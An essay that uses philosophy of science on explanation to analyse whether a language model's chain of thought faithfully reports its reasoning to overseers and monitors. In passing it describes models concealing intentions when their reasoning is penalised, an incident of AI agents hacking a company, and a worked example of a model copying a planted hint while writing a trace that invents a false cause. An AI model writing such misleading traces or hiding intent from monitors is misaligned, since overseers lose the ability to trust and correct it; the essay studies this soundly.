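# Ontic and epistemic conceptions of explanation in judging whether a model's chain of thought is faithful

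## Chains of thought, their overseers and the meaning of faithfulness

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. People, and increasingly other programs, read this text to find out how the model reached its answer. They are treating it as an explanation, and philosophers of science have disagreed for decades about what makes an explanation good. On the ontic conception, which the American philosopher Wesley Salmon named and defended, an explanation must track the objective structure, usually a causal one, that produced the thing explained. On epistemic and communicative conceptions, a good explanation helps a knower or an audience by showing that the event was to be expected, answering a question or producing understanding. The disagreement matters in practice when someone has to decide whether to rely on a model based on its written reasoning.

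*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a chain of thought. A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and tells the model to think step by step. A typical response finds the hypotenuse by Pythagoras' theorem, √(25 + 144) = 13, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Splitting a problem up in this way often improves the answer, so developers now build reasoning models that do it without being told to. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes these as systems explicitly trained to produce extended thinking traces by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for outputs that score well. According to OpenAI, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The essay *What is reasoning* points out that the model writes the trace as ordinary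 text in a scratchpad, and software then routes that text into a separate stream.

A chain of thought is part of the process that produces a model's answer, since the model draws on the text it has written, and readers also take it as a report of that process. A student's written working in an exam has the same two roles, and an examiner knows that a candidate can copy the result from a neighbour and write plausible working above it.

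### Who reads the text, and for what

From here on, "overseer" means whoever reads a chain of thought to decide whether to trust, correct or stop a model. Often this is a person. When a Gemini model gives an unexpected response, Google advises developers to study the account of the model's thinking, see how it broke the task down, and use that to steer it towards the right result. Young describes a more ambitious hope, that human overseers will detect flawed logic, biased reasoning or deceptive intent before harm occurs.

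An overseer can also be an automated monitor, typically another language model that reads far more traces than people could. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Graders, the programs that score a model's outputs during training, are a third kind of overseer when they read the reasoning as well as the answer. Training adjusts the model according to their scores, and Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a chain of thought can lead a model to hide an intention without changing its behaviour.

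Researchers also rely on the text. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers whose abstracts mention chains of thought and sorted them by what they claim for the technique. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's internal computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI and 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems. These figures are rough, because a language model sorted the papers from excerpts and the subgroups are small, but they suggest that this reliance is common in fields where mistakes can do serious harm.

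The amount an observer can read in a chain of thought varies from model to model. Davies and Bearman report that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed a substantial drop in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a property of the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. OpenAI also disclosed that the model could complete many more tasks without any chain of thought.

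### Faithfulness and plausibility

Barez and colleagues define an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced a particular output. The thing explained is an event, the model's giving this answer on this occasion. It is easy to confuse this with explaining why the answer is correct. The derivation above shows why a triangle with legs 5 and 12 has a perimeter of 30, and it would do so equally well in a textbook, where it would explain nothing about a model. It explains the model's answer only if the model reached 30 by those steps or by something close enough to them.

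The usual terms for this difference come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on how to evaluate explanations of language-processing systems. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg took both terms from earlier work and objected that researchers kept measuring plausibility while claiming faithfulness. They ask the reader to imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge confidence in the prediction for reasons unrelated to how the model made it.

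An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for each decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust decisions explained by punctuation marks, and they perform better with the system than without it, even though every explanation it gives is false by design. Whether the users have any cause for complaint is an important question that the example leaves open, but it does show that explanations can help people succeed at a task without being at all faithful.

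For reasons like these, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. This is sound as a point about reading explanations, but a person can still test faithfulness by experiment, for instance by altering the input and watching what the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes much the same point, keeping the pair of terms and adding that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Some explanation methods fail such a check badly, giving the same output even after someone has replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers.

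Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a method just because its design makes it look transparent. Their example was attention, a mechanism that models use to weight parts of their input. Researchers had read those weights as explanations until later studies questioned this. The warning also applies to reasoning models, though Jacovi and Goldberg were not writing about them. We still need to check whether a model's reasoning led to its answer, even though it is natural to assume so when the reasoning comes first.

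*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats legibility, meaning whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, as separate from whether the reasoning is the model's own. Plausibility now has to cover machine readers too. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models a security analysis by another model, along with the code and a reference answer. The analysis blamed a memory overflow on null characters embedded in the text. All three models accepted it, but human reviewers rejected it because the mechanism it described cannot occur. The jury misjudged whether the analysis was correct, which is a separate question from whether it was faithful, but the example shows that a monitor can find a bad account convincing.

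Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it loses information, and for some inputs the loss will be apparent. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, which can be as small as a single input. An overseer usually has to judge a single case, the trace for one particular answer.

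Later definitions specify more exactly what an explanation must be faithful to. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. Such an abstraction is a simpler causal model whose variables map onto the system's internal states so that interventions on both give matching results. A chain of thought can meet this standard without mentioning every internal step. Li and colleagues require that the model's internal activations encode the content of a reasoning step and that this encoding contributes causally to the output. Definitions like these make faithfulness a causal notion, and to that extent they lean towards the ontic side of the philosophers' dispute. But a definition of faithfulness cannot settle whether an overseer should ask for faithfulness first.

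### Summaries of reasoning

Many overseers never see the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models only if they ask for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and supplies a summary on request, and Google offers what it calls thought summaries. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers a model that does produce the raw text for whoever runs it, and Google Cloud's *Thinking* states that users of its Agent Studio tool can view the full thinking process.

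Anthropic mentions preventing misuse as a reason for withholding raw chains of thought, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries. Davies and Bearman add that competitors could train their own models on raw traces and that dangerous information sometimes surfaces in them, but they still want qualified third parties to have access. When Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries, developers who had used the raw thoughts for debugging protested. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports a Google product manager's reply that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few users of the Gemini app read the thoughts.

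The change matters for judging faithfulness because the summary is a report of a report and can introduce errors of its own. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers: the internal computation, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a summary, and the explanation that a product displays. They note that a summariser may remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader would use to gauge the model's confidence, and may add coherence that the original lacked. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model is asked for the capital of France. The summary includes the thought that it might be nice to add "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, but the answer is one bare sentence. A reader cannot tell whether the model considered adding this and decided against it, or whether the thought came from the summariser.

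The final answer is also a poor substitute for the trace. Young planted hints in questions to 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of cases in their thinking text, but in about 28.6% in their answer text, according to a keyword count. Two overseers who read different texts from the same run could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the model.

### One wrong answer and three traces

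Barez and colleagues vary the triangle example by adding a false hint to the prompt, a sum that comes to 32, and observe that a model might copy the figure without mentioning its source. Suppose that the model answers 32 when the prompt contains a note giving the perimeter as 32, and answers 30, which is correct, when the note is absent. Suppose also that the difference persists over many runs, so it is not due to chance. Here are three chains of thought that the model might have written before answering 32, all of them raw text rather than summaries.

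- Trace A: The note in the prompt gives the perimeter as 32. I will follow the note. Total 32.
- Trace B: The hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13. The sides are 5, 12 and 13. Total 32.
- Trace C: The hypotenuse is 15. The sides are 5, 12 and 15, and 5 + 12 + 15 = 32. Total 32.

All three are perfectly legible and end in the same mistake. In each case the note caused the difference between 32 and 30, but comparing the results with and without the note does not show the internal process by which it did so.

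Someone who asks for true causes would say that trace A names what made the model answer 32. They would say that trace B leaves out the one thing that mattered, since nothing in a correct derivation of 13 leads to 32, and that trace C replaces the real cause with an invented one.

Someone who asks for an intelligible account would also be content with trace A at first, because it shows why the model gave such an odd answer. Trace B would seem broken to this person at the last line, because 5, 12 and 13 do not add up to 32. Trace C would seem better than trace B, at least to a reader who does not check the 15, because every line after it follows from the one before.

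So the trace that looks most deceptive by one standard looks quite satisfactory by the other when read quickly, and an overseer with many traces to review will mostly read quickly. Which standard should the overseer use?

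## The ontic conception: explanations must track real causes

The demand that an explanation name real causes grew out of dissatisfaction with Carl Hempel's account of explanation, which most philosophers of science accepted in the middle of the twentieth century. Hempel held that an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the event to be explained. The premises state at least one law of nature and the particular conditions that held before the event. Anyone who had known the premises in time could have predicted the event, so the argument shows that it was to be expected. If the argument relies on a law that gives only probabilities, the premises must make the event highly probable.

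Hempel required more of an explanation than that somebody finds it convincing. Gim (2023), in *The ontic-epistemic debates of explanation revisited*, lists four of Hempel's conditions. The conclusion must follow from the premises, and the premises must include general laws, have empirical content and be true. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, quotes Hempel's remark that an appeal to fate or to God's plans may well resolve a questioner's perplexity and still be inadequate for science. Since Hempel already required true premises, his critics had to show that an argument with true premises and good logic can still fail to explain its conclusion.

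### The barometer and the decaying atom

The best-known attempt uses a barometer:

- Whenever the reading on this barometer falls sharply, a storm follows.
- The reading has just fallen sharply.
- Therefore a storm will follow.

In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a chapter of his 1989 history of the subject, Salmon grants that a barometer's falling reading is a satisfactory basis for predicting a storm, but denies that it helps explain the storm. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, and the storm would come even if someone jammed the needle in place.

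A defender of Hempel might reply that the first premise is not really a law, since barometers break. Hempel's defenders did respond to counterexamples by tightening the definition of a law, for instance by forbidding any mention of particular people, places or times. But this reply fails against another case, which Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, takes from Sylvain Bromberger. With the sun at 45 degrees, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the length. We can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the position of the sun and the same laws, but nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow. The two arguments are equally sound, and Hempel's conditions do not distinguish between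 them, even though the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

The highlighted punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system resemble the barometer because users could predict an error from them, even though the marks had nothing to do with how the system reached its decision.

Radioactive decay raises the opposite difficulty. An atom may decay in the next minute even though its chance of doing so was very small. Physicists know the statistical law that governs such decays, and as far as they can tell, nothing else determines when a particular atom will decay. The decay follows a law, but nobody could have expected it. Hempel held that an account does not explain an event if it makes the event improbable, so on his view the decay has no explanation.

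Salmon credits the philosopher of science Peter Railton with seeing what had gone wrong. Hempel wanted an explanation to give an event "nomic expectability", and Railton pointed out that this phrase treats two properties as one. An event has nomicity if it falls under a law, and it has expectability if the law and the circumstances make it likely. The decay has only nomicity. Railton proposed treating lawfulness as the key to explanation and accepting accounts of improbable events as explanations if they meet certain conditions. Gim repeats a medical example of the same point. About a quarter of people with latent, untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain. The infection does not make paresis likely in any given patient, but it helps explain the paresis of those who develop it.

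When Salmon reread Hempel's long 1965 essay, he found that Hempel had described explanation in two ways that do not agree. Near the beginning, Hempel writes that an explanation is an argument to the effect that the phenomenon "was to be expected in virtue of certain explanatory facts". At the end, he writes that explanations give us systematic understanding of phenomena "by showing that they fit into a nomic nexus", or web of laws. The first description concerns what a person who has the argument is entitled to expect, and the second concerns the event's place in the world. Salmon suspected that Hempel had not noticed the difference. It is easy to miss with eclipses and falling stones, because anyone who knows how these events fit into the web of laws can also predict them, whereas an atom's decay fits into the web but remains unpredictable.

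Craver considers a more charitable reading, on which the logical necessity in Hempel's arguments was meant to mirror a necessity in nature. The two descriptions would then be nearly equivalent. Craver doubts that Hempel could have accepted this reading, because strict empiricists like him did not believe in natural necessity beyond the regularities we observe.

### Salmon's three conceptions

The labels "epistemic" and "ontic" come from the philosopher Alberto Coffa, who used them in 1977 to compare Hempel's account of statistical explanation with Salmon's. In Hempel's epistemic account, the probability is a relation between statements and depends on what scientists already know, and a higher probability makes a better explanation. In Salmon's ontic account, the probabilities are objective frequencies in the world, and an explanation must get them right, whether they are high or low. A 1976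 paper by D. H. Mellor suggested a third conception, which Salmon called modal, and in 1982 Salmon first set out all three together.

On the modal conception, we explain an event by showing that it had to happen. Most philosophers who held this view accepted that an event has no explanation if nothing necessitated it. Mellor tried to extend the view to chance events by arguing that a high probability necessitates an event to some degree. Salmon did not think this could work. Measuring such degrees would require assigning probabilities to every statement in a language before looking at any evidence, and there are infinitely many ways to do that, with no reason to prefer any one of them.

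The epistemic conception treats explaining as an achievement of knowledge, and Salmon distinguishes three versions of it. Hempel held the inferential version, in which explanations are arguments. James Greeno and Joseph Hanna developed the information-theoretic version, in which a theory explains to the extent that it improves our predictions. The erotetic version, named after erotetic logic, the logic of questions, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Its best-known exponent is Bas van Fraassen.

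On the ontic conception, we explain an event by fitting it into objective patterns in the world, regardless of what anyone knows or expects. If determinism were true, the modal, epistemic and ontic conceptions would rarely differ in what they count as an explanation, because an event necessitated by the laws would also fit the pattern and be expected by a sufficiently well-informed person. They differ over chance events. The modal conception leaves no room for statistical explanation, Hempel's version of the epistemic conception requires high probabilities, and on the ontic conception a low probability explains as well as a high one, provided it is the true probability.

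Salmon also asked what an explanation gives us beyond a good description. On the modal conception, we learn what is necessary and what is impossible. On van Fraassen's view, we gain nothing special, since an explanation is ordinary descriptive information that answers someone's question. Salmon could find no satisfactory answer for Hempel's account, because laws and predictions already seem to belong to our descriptive knowledge, though he suggested that a defender could appeal to how explanations organise what we know. His own answer was that we learn the mechanisms that produced the event.

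Salmon developed this view with a theory of causation, which distinguishes causal processes from pseudo-processes by whether they can transmit a mark. A moving car is a causal process, because a scratch made on its door is still there a block later. The car's shadow is a pseudo-process, because it bends as it passes over a post but then returns to its old shape. Two causal processes interact when they meet and both are changed afterward, as when two cars collide. Shadows that cross don't change each other. Causal processes and their interactions make up the causal nexus, and to explain an event is to show how it fits into that nexus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that Salmon allowed for two ways of doing this, tracing the event's causal history and describing the internal mechanisms that account for its nature.

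Salmon admitted that he could not define transmission or interaction without relying on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. He had no analysis of counterfactuals, though he did have a method for testing the ones he needed. This is a minor drawback when judging a chain of thought. The claim that the note in the prompt caused the model to answer 32 implies the counterfactual that the model would have answered otherwise without the note. Anyone can test this by removing the note and running the model again.

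The ontic conception does not depend on marks and collisions either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Salmon drew nearly all his examples from physics, with billiard balls a typical case. Such examples are not much help with a computer program. But Salmon left room for "mechanisms of other types perhaps", and Railton also held the ontic conception while being more lenient than Salmon about non-causal explanation.

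### Is the mechanism itself the explanation?

Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, quotes Salmon as saying that a believer in the ontic conception can describe explanations in two ways. She can say that explanations exist in the world, so that the explanation of a fact is whatever brought it about, or that an explanation consists of sentences that report such facts. Salmon seems to have regarded the choice as mostly a matter of linguistic habit, though he often wrote as if the explanation in the world came first. Later philosophers have turned these ways of talking into two separate theses, with very different consequences for judging a text.

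The stronger thesis is that the mechanism in the world is itself the explanation. Craver is its best-known defender, and he argues for it by distinguishing four senses of "explain". His example is the action potential, the electrical pulse with which a nerve cell sends a signal:

- In the communicative sense, Jon, a neuroscience teacher, explains the action potential to his class.
- In the ontic sense, the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains the action potential.
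- In the textual sense, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a famous set of equations, explains the action potential.
- In the cognitive sense, Jon's mental representation of the mechanism explains the action potential.

All four senses also apply to the model that answered 32. An engineer can explain the answer to a colleague, a paragraph in her report can explain it, and her mental picture of what happened can arguably explain it too. The note in the prompt explains the answer whether or not she finds the note.

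To show that these senses differ, Craver tries to combine them in the sentence "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential." It sounds odd because Jon explains the action potential by lecturing about it, while the ions explain it by producing it. Craver then argues that the ontic sense stands apart because the other three depend on creatures who communicate, read or think. We naturally say that undiscovered phenomena have explanations, and that even phenomena too complex for anyone ever to understand have them. Such statements would make little sense if explanations existed only where somebody had produced one.

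According to Craver, the ontic sense also sets the standard for the other senses of explanation. Suppose Jon teaches his class that tiny black holes inside the cell produce action potentials, and the students follow the lecture and repeat it correctly in the exam. Jon has communicated perfectly, but his students have only an illusion of understanding, because the cell contains no black holes. An ontic explanation, which exists in the world, cannot fail like this. Craver writes, "Ontic explanations are not texts; they are full-bodied things," and adds that they are neither true nor false.

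Wright thinks this is a mistake about language that has led to a mistake about explanation. He concedes that the combined sentences sound odd, and gives his own example about an airliner crash in Florida, "The investigator and the oxygen canisters explained why the ValuJet crash occurred." But this is only one of several tests linguists have for ambiguity, and Wright argues that "explain" fails the others. For instance, a sentence that seems to contradict itself can usually be true if the repeated word is ambiguous. "That bank is not a bank" may be true of the side of a river, but "to explain is to not explain" is false on any reading.

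Wright argues that the combined sentence sounds odd because "the canisters explain the crash" is shorthand or metaphor, like "my car refuses to start". It would be silly to conclude from the remark about the car that "refuse" has a special mechanical sense. The sentence about the canisters means that somebody can explain the crash by citing them.

Wright argues that the stronger thesis, taken literally, confuses causes with explanations. A loudspeaker squeals when a microphone picks up its sound and feeds it back into the amplifier. This process has a wavelength and involves electrical equipment. The explanation of the squeal has different properties, such as being approximately true, well supported by evidence and free of irrelevant details. The verbs "cause" and "explain" also behave differently in sentences. Slipping on a banana peel may cause me to fall down the stairs, but it cannot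 "explain me to fall" down them.

Wright had made a related argument earlier with the philosopher of biology William Bechtel, and Gim reports it with approval. People often give erroneous explanations. If the explanation of a phenomenon is just the mechanism behind it, it is hard to see what an erroneous explanation could be, since the mechanism it describes doesn't exist. We would then have to say that Jon's students had learned something that does not exist.

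In her master's thesis, *Against the Linguistic Strategy for the Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, Fensholt (2017) disagrees with Wright about the facts of language. She grants that "explain" has several related senses, but objects that Craver needs the ontic sense to be the literal and primary one, and the evidence is against this. The *Oxford English Dictionary* records "explain" in the sense of making something intelligible in 1425 and in the ontic sense only in 1786. Compounds such as "explain away" do not draw on the ontic sense. She also notes that the sentences Craver offers as support can be taken literally only if the ontic sense is the literal one. They do not support his claim, because the same could be said of any of the four senses and the sentences that use it.

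I would put less weight on the dictionary than Fensholt does, but she hardly needs it, because she has a better argument. Craver observes that a good explanatory text depends on features of the world, since it has to describe them correctly. He then writes as if those features were themselves explanations. This does not follow, just as a coastline is not a map merely because a good map has to describe it correctly.

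Craver could reply that the linguistic tests are not decisive. Wright accepts this, but thinks it matters that so many of them agree. Craver could also reply that philosophers may introduce a technical sense of "explanation" if ordinary English lacks one, as physicists did with "work". Wright answers that we already have the word "mechanism" for mechanisms, so introducing a second word would add nothing and would mean assuming the stronger thesis instead of arguing for it. Craver mentions in a footnote that the German verb *erklären* has no ontic sense, and Fensholt reasonably asks why English should be the better guide to what explanations are.

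The argument from error is easier to answer. Craver can say that an erroneous explanation is erroneous in the textual or communicative sense. Jon's lecture exists, but it is a bad lecture because there are no black holes in the cell. This seems to be a good reply, but it means that every judgement that an explanation is right or wrong applies to a lecture, a text or a thought, and the explanation in the world is only the thing that these have to match. It is then unclear what Craver would lose by conceding the word "explanation" to Wright and calling that thing a mechanism.

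The two sides agree on a good deal. Wright accepts that good causal explanations correctly describe the causal structure of the world, but he thinks philosophers can say so without holding that the structure is itself an explanation. Fensholt states that she has not argued against the ontic view as such, only against this way of defending it. Gim notes that by 2014 Craver was less concerned with defining explanation than with identifying what separates good explanations from bad ones. Gim finds three separate questions in the literature: what makes something explanatory, what kind of thing an explanation is, and what makes an explanation good. A philosopher can agree with Wright on the second question and with Craver on the third.

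### Accuracy about what the event depends on

The weaker thesis, which is about representations, survives these objections. Povich, whose dissertation Craver supervised, gives a general version of it, on which a model explains "when and only when" it provides approximately true information about the structures in the world on which the phenomenon depends. By a model he means a scientific representation such as a set of equations or a diagram, but we can apply the condition to a paragraph of prose too.

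Povich's formulation refers to what the phenomenon depends on, and causes are only one case of this. He thinks philosophers were wrong to conclude from the barometer and the flagpole that all explanation is causal. In his view, these examples show that an explanation has to identify some real relation of dependence, which may be causal, may hold between a whole and its parts, or may be of some other kind. Such explanations all let us answer questions about how things would have gone if something had been different, but not every question like this is relevant. We can work out how high the pole would have been if the shadow had been longer, but the pole's height does not depend on the shadow, so the answer does not explain the height.

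In the triangle example, the model's answer of 32 depended on the note. Trace A passes Povich's test because it mentions the note, so a reader can infer that the answer would probably have been different if the note had been different or absent. Trace C, which gives a false hypotenuse of 15, fails the test because it wrongly suggests that removing the note would have changed nothing.

Second, Povich asks for information about the structure, not a description that matches it part by part. He was replying to Craver and David Kaplan's stricter principle that the variables in a model of a mechanism should correspond to the mechanism's components, and the relations between the variables to causal relations. Povich objects that we can learn something about a mechanism by being told what it is not like. A trace containing only the sentence "I did not get 32 by adding up the sides" would not map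 onto anything in the model's computation, but it would rule out one way the model could have reached its answer. On Povich's view, that could be explanatory if it was true.

Craver gives several examples of representations that are true, or nearly so, but fail to explain. Snell's law accurately describes how light bends when it passes from air into water, but not why it bends. Changes in blood oxygen allow researchers to infer which parts of a brain are active, but the activity explains the changes in the blood. People with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, but Carla's yellow fingers are irrelevant to an explanation of her cancer. An explanatory text must therefore be about the right things as well as being accurate about them. Similarly, "the model usually gives this answer to this prompt" may be true of a model, but it does not explain why the model gives that answer.

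Craver also uses an old distinction between how something could have come about and how it actually did. Doctors once believed that emotional stress caused gastric ulcers, but a bacterium causes them. The stress theory was coherent and would have been a good explanation if it had been true. Trace C likewise gives a possible cause rather than the actual one. It would be an excellent explanation of a model that answered 32 because it had mistaken the hypotenuse for 15.

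Illari (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, gives the most balanced treatment of the two conceptions. She argues that a good mechanistic explanation must satisfy two sets of norms. The ontic norms, which she takes from Craver, require it to describe the parts and activities that really produce the phenomenon and how they are organised. The epistemic norms, which she takes from Bechtel, require it to be something scientists can understand, communicate and use in further research. Illari thinks Craver and Bechtel agree that both sets are needed, and she thinks we should treat neither as fundamental. According to Gim, part of her reason is that we often cannot tell whether an explanation has the form it does because of one set of norms or both.

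Craver concedes much of this. He accepts that the structures in the world are often too complex and too full of distracting detail to communicate directly, and that they do not determine how to draw a diagram or organise a lecture. But he calls such matters "downstream" of the question of what explains what, and Illari disagrees. Others have moved further from Craver's position than she has. Gim describes an argument by Dingmar van Eck that epistemic norms come first, because researchers have to follow them in their experiments before they can say which factors are the causes.

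This argument is right about the order of inquiry, but it does not show what van Eck needs. Doctors had to rely on standards of evidence to find out that stress was the wrong explanation of ulcers, but it had been wrong all along because the bacterium was the cause. Similarly, an overseer needs good tests to find out whether a trace is accurate, but the trace is already accurate or inaccurate before she runs them.

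The stronger of the two theses cannot serve as a standard for a chain of thought. If the explanation of the answer 32 is the mechanism that produced it, then the explanation is an event in a computer, which can't be right or wrong. But the overseer wants to know whether to believe the text in front of her. The stronger thesis could also cause confusion, because a chain of thought is one of the causes of the answer as well as an apparent report on it. Suppose the note led the model to write the false 15 in trace C, and the model then used the 15 to reach 32. On the stronger thesis, writing trace C would be part of the mechanism and therefore part of the explanation, even though the trace would still be a misleading account of why the model answered as it did.

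The overseer can apply the weaker thesis, which comes very close to the definitions of faithfulness that researchers already use. It also does not depend on whether Craver or Wright is right about the word. However, I think she should rely on only half of Povich's formula, the claim that a text explains an answer only when it is accurate about what the answer depended on. This half disqualifies trace C. The other half, that a text explains whenever it is accurate in this way, is more doubtful if the explanation has to be useful to somebody. A printout of every number that the model computed on its way to 32 would contain a vast amount of accurate information about what the answer depended on, but no overseer could learn from it that the model had copied a note. Illari's epistemic norms would therefore rule it out as a good explanation.

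## Explanation as answering questions and producing understanding

The printout is useless to an overseer because it does not pick out the particular thing she wants to know. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starts from what the person asking wants to know. He takes explanations to be answers to why-questions, so he thinks a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions.

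### Why 32 rather than what?

On van Fraassen's account, a why-question Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩ has three parts. The topic, P, is the fact the questioner wants explained. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives containing P and the things that might have been true instead. The relevance relation, R, determines what sort of information would count as an answer, such as a cause, a motive or a function. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A stands in the relation R to P and X.

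People rarely spell out the contrast class. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* discusses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" may be a good answer if the questioner wants to know why Adam did not throw the apple away, but not if she wants to know why he chose it over the other fruits. She could use the same words to ask either question, and the context settles which one she means.

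Suppose an overseer asks why the model answered 32 to the triangle problem. If she means "why 32 rather than 30?", citing the note in the prompt is a good reply, because without the note the model answers 30. If she means "why 32 rather than no answer?", citing the note is a poor reply, because the model would have answered without it. It would be better to say that the user asked for a perimeter and gave the lengths of both legs, and that developers train such models to answer questions of this kind.

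An overseer who wants to prevent the mistake from recurring would probably ask why the model followed the note rather than pointing out that it was wrong. The model could have done neither without the note, so mentioning the note does not explain why it did one rather than the other. Trace A, which reports only that the model followed the note, answers "why 32 rather than 30?" very well, but it does not answer the overseer's question.

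The relevance relation matters just as much. Van Fraassen points out that we can answer "why does the blood circulate through the body?" by saying that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. Similarly, "why 30?" can be a request for a proof that the perimeter is 30 or for an account of what led the model to its answer.

Sometimes the right response to a why-question is to reject it. For van Fraassen, a question arises only if the background knowledge of the people discussing it implies that the topic is true and the alternatives false, and does not rule out every possible answer. Salmon's example is "why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?", which did not arise for him because he knew only that Hoffa, an American union leader, had disappeared. "Why is the perimeter 32?" does not arise for anyone who has done the sum correctly, yet trace C contains an answer to it, based on a false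 hypotenuse of 15. Similarly, an overseer should establish that a model tried to deceive its user before asking why it did.

Salmon doubts that every request for an explanation is a why-question. If we ask how mammals other than bats came to be in New Zealand, the answer is that people arrived in boats and later brought other animals. This explains how they got there but not why they came. Overseers often want to know how a model reached its answer, which seems to be the same kind of question. Van Fraassen's distinctions are still useful to them, because a how-question also has alternatives, since the model might have reached 32 by another route, and the person asking still has to decide what counts as relevant.

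Van Fraassen is less confident about what makes one answer better than another. He asks how probable A is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. A favours the topic if it makes the topic more probable relative to the alternatives. Suppose an overseer gives the model a 95% chance of answering 30 and a 1% chance of answering 32, then learns about the note and changes these figures to 10% and 85%. The odds of 32 against 30 rise from 1:95 to 8.5:1, so the note strongly favours 32. An answer can favour the topic even if it makes the topic less probable, as long as it reduces the chances of the alternatives by more.

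However, the overseer is asking because she has already seen the answer 32, so its probability for her is 1 and nothing can raise it. To assess the note, she has to set aside part of what she knows, and van Fraassen concedes that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to choose that part. Here she can ignore the output and the presence of the note. The choice would be harder with a long prompt in which many passages might have influenced the model.

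To compare answers, van Fraassen uses the idea that one fact can screen off another, making it irrelevant. He describes a university that admits a smaller proportion of women than of men because women tend to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so her choice of department explains her rejection better than her sex does. Similarly, once we know that the prompt contained a note reading 32, it adds nothing to say that the prompt contained a note.

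An answer can be good even if another fact screens it off. In a deterministic process, each state screens off the states before it, but van Fraassen accepts them all as equally good answers to the question of how things ended up as they did. Suppose the note led the model to 32 by way of the false 15 in trace C. An overseer who knew about the 15 might not need the note to predict the model's answer, but the note would still be a good explanation of that answer.

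### Can anything explain anything?

Van Fraassen thought his account solved the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel had treated the problem as purely practical, which satisfied few philosophers. Van Fraassen agreed with Hempel but told a story to make the idea more convincing. A guest at a French country house complains about the long shadow a tower casts over the terrace. His host replies that the shadow is long because the tower is 175 feet high, a height he chose because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old the year he built it. That night a maid tells the guest that the host really built the tower where he had killed a servant he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. Van Fraassen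 suggests that in this context the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

Salmon was not persuaded. He argued that the host wanted a shadow of that length before he built the tower, and that this desire explains the tower's height. If so, the story is not a case of an effect explaining its cause, and the flagpole remains a problem.

Philip Kitcher and Salmon made the more general objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that van Fraassen's formal account places no restriction on the relevance relation R. In logic, a relation is a set of pairs, so we can take any true statement A and any fact P and define R as the relation that holds only between A and the question about P. A is then relevant by definition, and on his account "because A" explains P.

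Their example is the death of President Kennedy on 22 November 1963. An astrologer explains why Kennedy died on that day rather than another by describing the positions of the planets at his birth. The description is true. According to the astrologer's theory, it makes the date certain or highly probable, and no other facts could matter more. The explanation therefore gets the highest possible score on all of van Fraassen's tests.

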